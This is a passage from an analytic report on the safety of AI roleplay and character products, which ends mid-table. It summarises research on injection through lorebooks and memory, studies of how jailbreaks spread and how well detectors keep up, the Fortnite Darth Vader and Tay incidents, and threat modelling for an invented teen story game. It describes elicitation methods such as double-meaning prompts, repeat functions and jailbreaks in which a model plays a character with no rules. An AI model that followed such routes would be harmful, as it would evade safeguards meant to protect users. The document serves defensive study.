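Nawal and colleagues describe the effect of the opposing pages as a 25% increase, but the rise of 0.45 points is a better guide because percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The replies often contained harmful details that were not on the page. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words, the models refused again. The page seems to bring out knowledge that the model already has.

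The increase also varied between models. The opposing pages raised scores by about 0.70 on average for the four versions of Qwen 2.5, and by 0.20 for the other four models. This fits Indira Saravanan and Fraser's finding that Qwen stood out. Among closed models, the increase was below 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These experiments used reference documents, so they only suggest what a lorebook might do. Marta's ferry times are unlikely to cause trouble. Entries about a poisoner's trade might make the model more likely to discuss real poisons, even if every entry focuses on the dangers. A reviewer looking for harmful entries would find none, so testers should also ask the model harmful questions about the subjects the stored text covers.

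### False and hostile memories

A false claim can do damage for longer if it is saved to memory. Suppose a 14-year-old tells Marta, as part of a story, that they are a 40-year-old sea captain. If the software saves "the user is 40", later conversations will start from that claim, with no sign that it came from a game. The story summaries in Berlaimont and colleagues' fantasy game had a similar weakness.

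Hostile text can also enter memory without the user noticing. Suppose the recruiter's tool in David C's example kept notes on how to judge applicants. An instruction hidden in one CV could end up in the notes and affect the scores of everyone who applied later. By then the CV would have left the context, and the instruction would look like the recruiter's own preference.

Nawal and colleagues measured persistence over a few turns. In one version of their test, the model fetched the page in response to a harmless request and received the harmful request in the next turn. The average score was 2.44, compared with 2.66 when the page and the harmful request came in the same turn and 1.80 with no page. Adding a harmless exchange in between lowered the score slightly, and a second made no further difference. The page's influence doesn't seem to fade quickly, but this is only weak evidence about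 a note that returns a month later.

### When other people use the stored text

Publishing a character puts one person's stored text into the contexts of everyone who talks to it. On Character.AI, new characters are public by default. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports a collection of 5,761,412 character descriptions by 337,863 creators. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) reports a separate collection of 2.1 million English-language greetings by around a million users. The platform announced lorebooks for creators in April 2026, according to Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update* (2026), so published characters may soon carry more text.

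A small number of characters get most of the attention. In Kieserman and colleagues' sample of the most popular characters, the median character had exchanged about 28.8 million messages with users, compared with 796 in a random sample. Reviewing the popular characters first would therefore cover a lot of use with little work. It would not protect a teenager whose classmate turns them into a character, because 30 pupils can use that character to hurt them in a few dozen messages, too few to make it popular.

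Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the platform used a basic keyword filter when people created characters. They still found a character described as a paedophile, and it remained on the site several months after they reported it.

Even a careful reader of character descriptions would miss some problems, because characters don't always behave as described. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied posts by 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord community, half of them aged 13 to 17. Young users complained that characters in wheelchairs walked and that characters started unwanted romances, even in stories about siblings. A platform therefore needs to see a character's replies as well as its card.

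### Checks from creation to chat

In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta describes a more layered system for user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Automatic classifiers run when the software generates a character, when a character or the model changes, and during chats. The system rejects any new character that fails a required safety rule, which engineers call a *fail-closed* design. Human reviewers check uncertain cases and characters that users report. During a chat, the system rejects unsafe messages from the user or the model. Meta releases a new model only after it passes automatic tests and red teaming, in which people attack it on purpose to find failures.

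Rejecting characters by default makes sense at creation, because a creator can revise a harmless character that fails, while a harmful one that passes may reach millions of people. The number of wrongful rejections still grows with the size of the platform. A check that wrongly rejected 1% of harmless characters would turn away nearly 58,000 from a collection as large as Kieserman and colleagues'.

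Meta's models also got better at following the instructions creators write for a character, with the rate rising from 59.2% to 84.8% over successive versions. This helps people whose characters don't match their descriptions, but a model that follows character cards more closely will presumably follow harmful ones more closely too.

Checks made when a character is created can't cover the conversation that follows. Kieserman and colleagues point out that the model writes part of any sexual roleplay, so nobody can review it before it appears, and they expect platforms will also need to audit replies. The same reasoning applies to violence or dangerous advice. Meta's checks during chats partly address this problem.

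Strict limits may also lead users to move to less regulated services. Kieserman and colleagues suggest this could happen with users who find Character.AI too restrictive, but they infer it from complaints on Reddit and did not measure how many people left. Those who do leave could end up less safe, since the worst platform in Wei and colleagues' tests gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the safest.

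This possibility is a reason to make filters more accurate, starting with the blocks that users complain about. Young users complained on Discord that filters blocked fantasy violence and slapstick, such as a dragon attacking a village or a character throwing a punch. A platform could allow these scenes at little risk and give people less reason to leave. It should still refuse to host a character built to humiliate a classmate, even if another service would accept it.

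### Repairs and their limits

The product's software can record where each piece of stored text came from. It can use that record to *label sources* and to keep user-written text out of the system message, whatever role its author chose. Training on such labels, as in the LLMON research, may help a model treat lore as material to read. But labels can't be expected to prevent the effect that Nawal and colleagues found, because a page of warnings has its effect without giving orders. Labels may be more useful to people. If a memory screen shows that a note came from an uploaded file, the user may notice that they never wrote it.

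*Limits on what stored text may change* offer firmer protection. Code can stop cards, lorebooks and memories from changing a verified age or a content rating, just as it can with claims narrated in a story. It can also let a card add to the operator's system prompt without replacing it. Code can't enforce a rule that lore must never change what real-world help the model gives, because whether a reply breaks that rule depends on what the reply means.

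Nawal and colleagues found that filters that try to judge meaning work poorly on stored text alone. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act. When given each page together with the harmful request, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless pairs. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request for a summary, it flagged only 35.0%.

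Filtering finished replies worked better. Without a filter, 47.1% of replies scored 3 or more for harm when the model had fetched a page, compared with 28.7% when it had not. With the filter, those rates fell to 5.1% and 3.6%. But the filter's false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, which would be too high for users who already complain that content about dragons gets blocked.

*Expiry* limits how long a bad note can do harm, but it doesn't prevent harm before the note expires. SillyTavern has timed entries for storytelling, and a memory feature could use the same idea to drop facts about an adventure when it ends, while keeping a note of the user's allergy until the user deletes it. The feature must also delete any summary that repeats an expired note, or the claim will survive there.

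Finally, a company should *re-check characters when the model changes*, because earlier results apply only to the old model. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one every five weeks. Re-testing millions of characters each time would be expensive, so a company could begin with the popular ones, those that barely passed last time, and a random sample of the rest.

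These tests have to include the lorebook, because a conversation that never mentions the bell can't test Marta's rhyming. SillyTavern also lets authors give an entry a random chance of appearing, and its manual suggests a 1% chance per message of waking an ancient god. A 100-message test would have only about a 63% chance of triggering that entry at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Test software can avoid the wait by inserting each entry directly. But 20 entries allow more than a million combinations, too many to try them all, so testers could concentrate on entries that share trigger words or activate one another.

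## How elicitation routes spread among users of AI products

Testers can try only a small share of what users will say to a product, and users tell one another what works. Journalists recorded how fast this happened after Epic Games released an AI-driven Darth Vader in Fortnite, its online shooting game.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Fortnite players who defeated Darth Vader could recruit him to their squad and talk to him by voice. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) explains that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and an ElevenLabs model converted them to speech in the voice of the late James Earl Jones. The times below are Eastern and come from PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025).

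| 16 May 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | Vader goes live |
| By 8:30 | A clip of him swearing is circulating |
| About 9:10 | A clip appears in which he says a homophobic slur |
| 11:19 | Epic announces a hotfix, a small repair made while the game is running |

Fortnite's AI Darth Vader had three layers of safeguards. Gemini has adjustable safety settings, and Epic told Game File that it had added system instructions and filters (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). One instruction was never to say or repeat an offensive word, according to a leak described in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). Parents could also restrict the feature, and players who kept trying to make Vader break the rules risked a penalty.

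The swearing clip came from the streamer Loserfruit, who swore at Vader while asking what food he ate. Vader repeated the word and told her that such vulgarity did not become her. A stern villain might well say this, but quoting the word to condemn it still meant saying it. It's unclear why the filters let such a common swear word through.

In the slur clip, someone had apparently asked Darth Vader for British slang for cigarettes. The question is innocent, and so is the answer when it refers to cigarettes. A check on the player's message would probably find nothing wrong, and a model judging the whole conversation might pass the reply too. But the squad heard a slur in Vader's voice, and people who saw the clip online may not have heard the question.

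Epic replied under the clip that Vader had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had fixed that response. Fixing one word or question leaves the method available, since a player can get Vader to echo a different insult or ask him about another word with two meanings. PC Gamer also saw signs that he would say made-up names that look harmless in writing but sound obscene aloud, which a filter on written text can easily miss. Epic quickly repaired each slip, but Taylor-Hill judged in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* that the job was "proving tricky".

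Epic also said it had issued a hotfix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game", although its public notice came at 11:19, more than four hours after launch. Both can be true, because Epic was counting from the incident to the repair, not to the notice. If Vader swore shortly before 8:30, a repair within half an hour would have been in place by about 9:00. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* also puts the swearing fix early in the morning, though it relies on the same statement from Epic. On this timing, the slur clip appeared just after the swearing fix, so the fix evidently didn't cover the slur, unless the players had recorded the clip earlier.

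Game exploits can take years to go from a surprising result to a trick that anyone can copy. With Vader, that took players a morning, partly because they could copy the trick by saying one sentence. They also had an audience. PC Gamer reports that Loserfruit's squad whooped with laughter when Vader swore, and the clip was soon circulating on X.

### Tay's repeat function

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and was meant to talk like a teenager. CNN (2016) reports that people could tell Tay to repeat after them, and it would post whatever they said. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Tay was soon praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline the day after launch.

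Like LambdaMOO's voodoo doll, the repeat function let one person make another appear to say something, in this case a large company. Anyone could explain it in a sentence, so a crowd could use it immediately. Fortune (2016) reported that many of the pranksters came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Microsoft called the incident a coordinated attack and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

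Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, a similar chatbot, without such trouble. But it evidently learned little from XiaoIce about how Twitter's users would behave. Tay also picked up language from its conversations, so one person's abuse could affect what it said to others, whereas in Fortnite the players learned from one another.

### Why people do it

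Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and talked about it openly. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The participants included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

Most did it for fun. One person asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Another would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two trying variations. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control.

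Attention mattered too. One participant had ChatGPT rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. A former improviser said that publishing an output and answering the replies were part of the play. Others attacked models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so.

Users who looked for elicitation routes built on each other's work. One of them thought the active group on Twitter was at most a dozen people, who shared ideas in group chats. Even a professional red team that started with academic methods later built its tools the way Twitter users did.

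The sample leaves out the people a company would worry about most. Inie and colleagues recruited the most active participants in public discussions, all of whom said they meant no harm. The group was also mostly male, because only four of the 12 women and other non-male people the researchers approached agreed to an interview.

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who use these methods for a quite different reason, to expose social media accounts they suspect of being bots. They hope the account will obey an absurd order. The paper's example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot of an account spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine. An attempted jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the user intends harm.

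### Where jailbreaks appear

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured how jailbreaks spread beyond small groups. They collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. The sources included Reddit, prompt-sharing websites and Discord, a chat service whose communities people join by invitation.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. A company might therefore learn a lot by following a few dozen accounts.

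Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small families involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, and appeared on seven of the 14 sources. They suggest that people keep sharing and varying the prompts that work, and stop using the others.

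Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The oldest large family, which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, appeared in one Reddit community on 8 January 2023 and had spread to other Reddit communities and to Discord about a month later. Another family, called "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Its users on Discord had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

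These delays are from 2023 and were already changing that year. From September, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and two large families of jailbreaks appeared only on a single website. People had also begun to publish a jailbreak and a model together as a service. Like the bots for the online game Tibia, such a service lets someone use an exploit without understanding it.

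Users may not need much skill to jailbreak a model. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreaks from specialist communities with those on general chat platforms and found mostly negligible or small differences in complexity. Ordinary users might be copying the specialists, or simple attempts might be enough for both groups.

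### How often shared jailbreaks work

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families, on questions that OpenAI's policy told models not to answer. On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one almost always worked. But all 55 came from families that had already lasted. The questions also covered subjects such as legal opinions and political campaigning, which models often answered without a jailbreak, so the figure overstates how often the prompts obtained anything dangerous.

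In a more recent study, *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. They gathered 198 distinct attack prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, rewrote or disguised each one in 71 ways, and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time overall, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% of replies were neither clear refusals nor full compliance.

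| Source | Share of the prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Gasmi and colleagues describe 42.9% as Discord's share of first sightings of prompts. But they took a snapshot and didn't follow prompts from site to site, so some of the prompts they found on Discord may have started elsewhere.

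The 2% figure is only a rough guide. For a smaller set of tests sorted by risk score, the paper reports success rates of 11.3% for low-risk prompts and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure. The average also includes many disguises that rarely work, and a user can choose the better ones. Emotional appeals succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a simple letter-substitution cipher. Only 16.9% of the disguises had meaningful success against more than one family of models, so a trick that works on one company's product may well fail on another's.

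The success rate depends heavily on whether researchers test everything people post or only what other users have kept. The fall from 68.5% to 2% doesn't measure how much models improved, because the two studies chose prompts and counted success differently. All the models in both studies are also well behind current ones.

### How quickly defences go out of date

Companies often use a separate *detector* to check each message before it reaches the model. They can retrain a small detector every week, while retraining the main model is slow and expensive. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors keep up as jailbreaks change.

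No company would provide its traffic, so the study used simulated traffic. For each day from February to December 2023, the simulation drew ten jailbreaks from an archived website where users voted on which ones worked. Half the draws represented novices, who were assumed to choose prompts in proportion to total votes. The other half represented experienced users, who were assumed to choose in proportion to how fast votes were rising. Given a choice between prompt A, which has 300 votes and gains five a day, and prompt B, which has 100 and gains 15, novices would choose A 75% of the time and experienced users would choose B 75% of the time.

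The researchers added 19,650 harmless messages from real chats and about 900 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, which they checked by hand. They removed 1,036 of that collection's entries because they were long roleplay stories written to get explicit content and couldn't be reused for other requests. The count of 1,405 jailbreaks therefore probably includes many such stories. A detector for a general chatbot might reasonably ignore them, but they could be a large part of the problem on a roleplay product.

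A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. To correct this, the researchers had the detector label new messages each week, then retrained it as though those labels were correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless messages, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one they never updated. Retraining on labels written by people did no better.

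Self-training works when new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were new to it. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

Another method for detecting unfamiliar attacks tests what a message does. If a reply seems harmful, the software replaces the harmful request in the user's message with each of ten others on different subjects, and sends each version to a model. Harmful answers on at least five subjects suggest that the surrounding text is a reusable jailbreak. The method caught 51% of the messages using one unfamiliar attack and 79% of those using another. It also raised ten false alarms per 1,000 harmless messages, so it's better for alerting staff than for blocking people automatically. It can't recognise a jailbreak story that works for only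 one request.

These results assume that attackers don't know about the detector and put everything in one message. Shen and colleagues found that rewording an attack can help it get around a defence. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The most effective ones still succeeded 47.7% of the time, and changing one word in ten raised this to 85.7%. OpenAI's fix seems to have depended partly on exact wording, much as Epic's depended on a particular exchange.

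### Forums that teach people to cause harm

Most of the people in these studies were trying to get text out of a chatbot. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined communities that exist to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The researchers analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, from June to November 2025. Much of the 4chan activity involved image models that people adapt and run on their own computers, although xAI's general-purpose Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models.

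Asking someone else to make an image almost never worked. Only 62 of 17,702 such requests on 4chan got a reply containing an image or a tool. People who wanted images therefore had a reason to learn to make them, and members whom the researchers call "educators" posted guides and answered questions. One user asked for a copy of a guide they could no longer find, which an educator had saved, and later posted their first image.

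More than 95% of comments were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only a few hundred named accounts. Among these, 71 began by chatting or making requests and later posted images of their own, and 40 of the 71 had interacted with an educator first. This fits the idea that teaching creates new offenders but doesn't prove it, because the comparison leaves out people who interacted with educators and never made an image.

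It's also hard to tell whether enforcement pushed people onto 4chan. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, removed models that imitate real people, and mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues call this possible displacement, but their data starts in June, so it doesn't show how common such mentions were before the removal. The evidence is clearer that some long-standing members moved to encrypted groups, because they said so and gave US law as a reason.

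### Whether sharing does more harm or good

One view is that sharing elicitation routes multiplies harm, because people can then use routes they could never have found themselves. The opposing view is that most shared routes fail, and that developers learn what to repair from the public ones.

There is good evidence that developers and researchers use these warnings. Epic replied under the slur clip, and professional red teamers learned from Twitter. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers commonly said they took up the work after seeing users get past safeguards and post the conversations. However, the many small families in Shen and colleagues' data suggest that most shared jailbreaks don't spread far.

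I don't find the low average success rate of elicitation routes very reassuring, because users discard the routes that fail and share the ones that work. Someone who arrives later mostly finds routes that have worked, and even a rare success matters once others can copy it. A screenshot that warns the developer about a route helps only if the developer fixes more than the example it shows.

Whether publicising a route does more good than harm depends largely on who can fix it and what happens before they do. Epic controlled Vader completely, and the damage was mostly offence and embarrassment, so the public clips probably did more good than harm. The image forums are close to the opposite case, because no company can recall a model from someone's computer, and the people in the pictures suffer however quickly anyone learns of the method. A route to usable weapons instructions would be dangerous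 to publish even if the developer could fix it within a day, because one reader might be enough to cause serious harm. Someone who finds such a route should report it privately, which is easier if the company accepts such reports.

As in EVE Online, some people keep their routes to themselves, so those routes don't appear in public posts. The "Anarchy" prompts stayed on Discord for more than three months because their users asked others to keep quiet about them, and the image makers' encrypted groups are even harder to observe. A company whose product is targeted may have to find such routes in its own records of what people send to the model.

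## Building a threat model feature by feature

A company that waits for users to post the exploits they discover will learn of some too late and never learn of others. It can also look for exploits before launch by going through the product's features and asking how each could lead to harm. Security engineers have had methods for this kind of search since the late 1990s, but they designed most of them to find broken software. The case of the teenager who models a character on a classmate is a good test of these methods because every part of the app works as its developers intended.

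### Methods from software security

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's engineers six kinds of threat to look for, whose initials spell STRIDE. *20 Years of STRIDE* credits them with being the first to organise the search itself, at a time when experts mostly just presented their conclusions. Here is the list applied to the classmate case:

| Threat | Example in a story app | The classmate case |
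|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Logging in as another player | The teenager uses their own account |
| Tampering | Altering someone else's character | They write a new one |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a trace | The logs are complete |
| Information disclosure | Reading a private story | They read only their own |
| Denial of service | Crashing the server | The app runs normally |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining a moderator's powers | An ordinary player's powers are enough |

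Kohnfelder and Garg used "spoofing" to mean deceiving a system about who is using it, so the term doesn't cover the character. They also defined a threat by its effect on system resources such as files, which leaves out the classmate. They did include some threats that software can't fully address, such as administrators who use their powers carelessly, and told product teams to explain any that went unaddressed.

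Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes how the company later turned STRIDE into a routine. Engineers draw how data moves through the product, mark where privileges change, and check each part of the diagram for the threats that usually affect it. Microsoft matched threats to parts based on flaws it had already had to fix, and Shostack suggests that other organisations might replace these pairings. The company required a model of every new feature and of the product as a whole. In practice, the team that built a feature often modelled it, so a problem that appears only when two features interact could easily be nobody's responsibility.

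*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives, such as picking a safe's lock or learning its combination. Others are joint requirements, such as listening in on the safe's owner and getting the owner to say the combination aloud. A goal with alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a goal with joint requirements costs their sum. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe an employee with $20,000. If the owner pays the employee enough to push the bribe up to $80,000, the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats.

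Attack trees handle combinations of features well because they can show that an attack requires several conditions at once. But each tree starts from an attacker's goal, so it leaves out harm that nobody intends, such as a lonely player taking bad advice from a character. It also includes only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier advises handing the tree to someone else and repeating the process, possibly over several months.

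McDermott and Fox, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, define an *abuse case* as a complete interaction with a system that ends in actual harm. Revealing a secret key doesn't count until someone does damage with it. This definition is useful for AI products, where a shocking reply often hurts nobody. McDermott and Fox also describe each abuser's resources, skills and objectives, and they list a Malicious Student separately from the ordinary Student, which makes it harder to assume that customers mean well. But their form also asks which privileges the person abuses, and that field would be blank for the teenager.

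The closest fit is the *misuse case* of Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They start with a system's intended functions and look for harmful ways to use them, since many threats need nothing more. In their online shop, a crook can flood the system by registering as a customer over and over. In a plainer example from *Misuse Cases*, a driver who stops at a traffic signal gives a thief a chance to steal the car. Sindre and Opdahl's form records the misuser's profile, the worst outcome and what each affected person stands to lose, so the analysis now includes the classmate. Their definition needs adapting because it treats a misuse case as something the system should not allow. A story app should allow rude characters, and this one is harmful only because of whom it targets.

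### Attackers who only press buttons

Research on domestic abuse shows how much harm people can do with ordinary functions. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups in New York with 39 survivors of partner abuse and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, such as social workers and police officers. They identified 27 kinds of attack, most of which took no more skill than guessing a password, sending messages or setting up a fake profile.

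Freed and colleagues use the term *UI-bound adversary* for a common kind of attacker, one who has got into a victim's account or device but can do only what its normal interface allows. The teenager in the classmate case is using their own account, but is also limited to the normal interface. An alarm designed to detect stolen privileges would not be triggered by either of them.

Two findings apply to a character feature. Abusers posted threats in a private code that only the victim would recognise, so neither other people nor automatic filters detected them. A bully could do the same with a character that uses a nickname known only to one class at school. Abusers also drew in other people, such as a new partner who harassed the victim because of false stories. A bully could draw in a whole school by publishing a character.

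Bellini, writing on abusive partners, points out that people who design defences against phishing and fraud mostly plan for financially motivated adversaries and can overlook those who want coercion and control. Slowing an attack may deter a fraudster who has other targets, but it will do less against someone who is focused on one person and has plenty of time.

Freed and colleagues propose a safety review in which a security or privacy engineer takes the abuser's point of view and looks for ways each new feature could harm a victim. Their example is an app that shows the user's recent locations on its welcome page. Most users would hardly miss this feature, but an abuser would value it, so the company could remove it. All the survivors in their study were women and most had left their abusers, so its list of attacks is probably incomplete.

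### Catalogues and guidance for AI

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. EC-Council, a security training company, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, the catalogue suits teams that call or operate a model better than teams that train one, so it is relevant to the maker of a story app.

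Every technique in ATLAS is based on published research or a documented incident, as CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains. This keeps out speculation, but the catalogue will lag behind any feature that is really new. Much of the recent work concerns agents, AI systems that take actions with little supervision. A draft taxonomy of attacks that the US standards institute NIST (2026) released in November has the same focus. ATLAS and the NIST draft can help with threats such as hidden instructions in an uploaded file, but neither is a natural place to look for misuse such as bullying a classmate.

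Microsoft's guidance for AI systems is broader and covers accidents as well as attacks. The team starts by identifying what it wants to protect, including users' safety and trust, and writes down actions the system should never take. Microsoft notes that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components. It also recommends treating every place where outside text can influence the prompt or memory as high-risk by default. Almost every feature of a story game has such a place, so a team still needs a way to decide where to begin.

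Microsoft's *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker* gives designers more specific questions, such as whether someone could use a feature to imitate or trick people, and where a small constraint might stop abuse without spoiling the experience. In one of its examples, a finance assistant shows an employee a realistic, filled-in expense form, which would help someone forge a claim even though it leaks no real one.

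### A procedure

The steps below borrow from these methods and add questions suited to language models.

1. **List the features.** For each one, record who can write text into the context, what the output triggers, what the product stores and who sees it.
2. **Ask six questions of each feature**, given in the next table.
3. **Check the features in pairs.**
4. **Write the misuse cases.** Each names an actor, an aim, a feature, a harm and the evidence.
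5. **Rank them.**
6. **Choose a response.** The team can change the feature, limit it, gate it (restrict who can use it), monitor it or drop it.
7. **Name a signal that would reopen the decision.**

| Question about the feature | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Does it let the model speak as someone else? | Careless and villainous personas that weakened refusals |
| Does it accept what a user says as true? | Lie Buxi's brothers, who returned because a player typed it |
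| Does it grant a reward or trigger an action? | EVE Online's loyalty points |
| Does its effect persist? | A story character's age, saved as the user's own |
| Can people copy what they make with it? | Jailbreaks passed between forums |
| Does it have an audience? | Tay's repeat function |

A yes is a reason to examine the feature more closely, though the feature may turn out to be safe. A feature with several yeses usually deserves the first hour of the meeting.

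For *n* features, the number of pairs is:

**n(n − 1) / 2**

Eight features give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, which a team can get through in an afternoon at five or ten minutes each. They also give 56 groups of three, too many to discuss individually. Pairs are worth the time because the effects of features don't simply add up, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with the parts of a roleplay framing. The team can sort the pairs quickly by asking whether one feature's output can become the other's input, or whether one feature lets the other's output reach people it otherwise wouldn't. If a pair raises concern, the team can try adding a third feature.

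The evidence entry in a misuse case should show whether the case rests on an incident, a measured rate or only reasoning. Cases that rest only on reasoning still belong on the list, since McDermott and Fox warn against dismissing a case as unlikely too quickly. They also warn against listing too many cases, which often happens when people split one case over details that don't matter.

After choosing the responses, the team should repeat the analysis with those responses in place. Alexander, in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, treats the analysis as a game in which each side's move suggests the other's next one. When online Go services made disconnected players forfeit, cheaters began knocking their opponents offline. A second round of analysis could have helped the services anticipate this.

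Asking participants to "think like an attacker" may not be enough. Shostack found that this advice meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it, and compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. Participants can more easily imagine a named person with a motive, such as a 15-year-old who has just fallen out with a friend.

### A story game for teenagers

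Storyboat, an invented product, lets players aged 13 to 17 write interactive stories with an AI. Players aged 16 and over can turn on darker themes, such as graphic horror. The game has five features, so there are ten pairs of features.

| Feature | Who writes text into the context | What the output triggers | What the game stores | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom characters | The player who creates the character | Dialogue in the character's voice | The description | The creator, and everyone once it is public |
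| Lorebook | The same player | Background facts that shape the story | The entries | Usually only the creator |
| Memory | The software, from what the player says | Reminders in later stories | Notes about the player | The player, if they open the memory page |
| Voice | Nobody directly, since it reads the character's lines | Audio with adjustable pitch, age and accent | Clips that the player saves | Anyone who gets the clip |
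| Public sharing | Other players, through their characters | A page that anyone in the game can open | Published stories and characters | Every player |

Reviewing the features one at a time would miss this problem. Ada, who is 14, tells her favourite character in a private chat that she is nervous about Friday's match, and names her school. The memory feature saves this. The next day she writes a story with the same character, and partway through, the character wishes her luck on Friday and names the school. She publishes the story without rereading every line.

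Someone reviewing the memory feature would see a note that only Ada can read. Someone reviewing public sharing would see a player who chose to publish her own story. The harm comes from the two together, with no attacker involved. The team puts it on the list with five others:

| Misuse case | Actor and aim | Feature | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice in a crisis | A distressed player who trusts a character after months of chat | Custom characters and memory | The character goes along with thoughts of self-harm | A simulated conversation in which Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind |
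| Real help inside a scene | A player who wants to hurt someone | Custom characters and lorebook | Instructions that work outside the story | Chowdhury and colleagues' measured rates for roleplay framings, in small models |
| School named in a story | A player who only wants to publish | Memory and sharing | Strangers learn where a teenager will be | Reasoning from how the features work |
| A classmate's voice | A pupil who wants to humiliate another | Custom characters and voice | A clip that listeners take for a real recording | LambdaMOO's voodoo doll, and fake profiles described to Freed and colleagues |
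| False age | A 13-year-old who wants darker stories | Memory | Graphic horror shown to a younger child | Invented facts in Where Winds Meet |
| Slur clip | A performer who wants views | Voice | Offence, and embarrassment for the company | Darth Vader in Fortnite |

The misuse involving the classmate's voice also depends on combining two features. A screenshot of dialogue plainly comes from a game, and an adjustable voice reading a dragon's lines does no harm, but written dialogue read aloud in an adjustable voice can sound like evidence.

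### Ranking without multiplying scores

Many teams score each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and work down the list from the highest result. This method can go wrong, as two of Storyboat's cases show. In the last column, each step up a scale represents an assumed tenfold increase, so an impact of 5 is 10,000 units of harm and a likelihood of 3 is 100 cases a year.

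| Case | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice in a crisis | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
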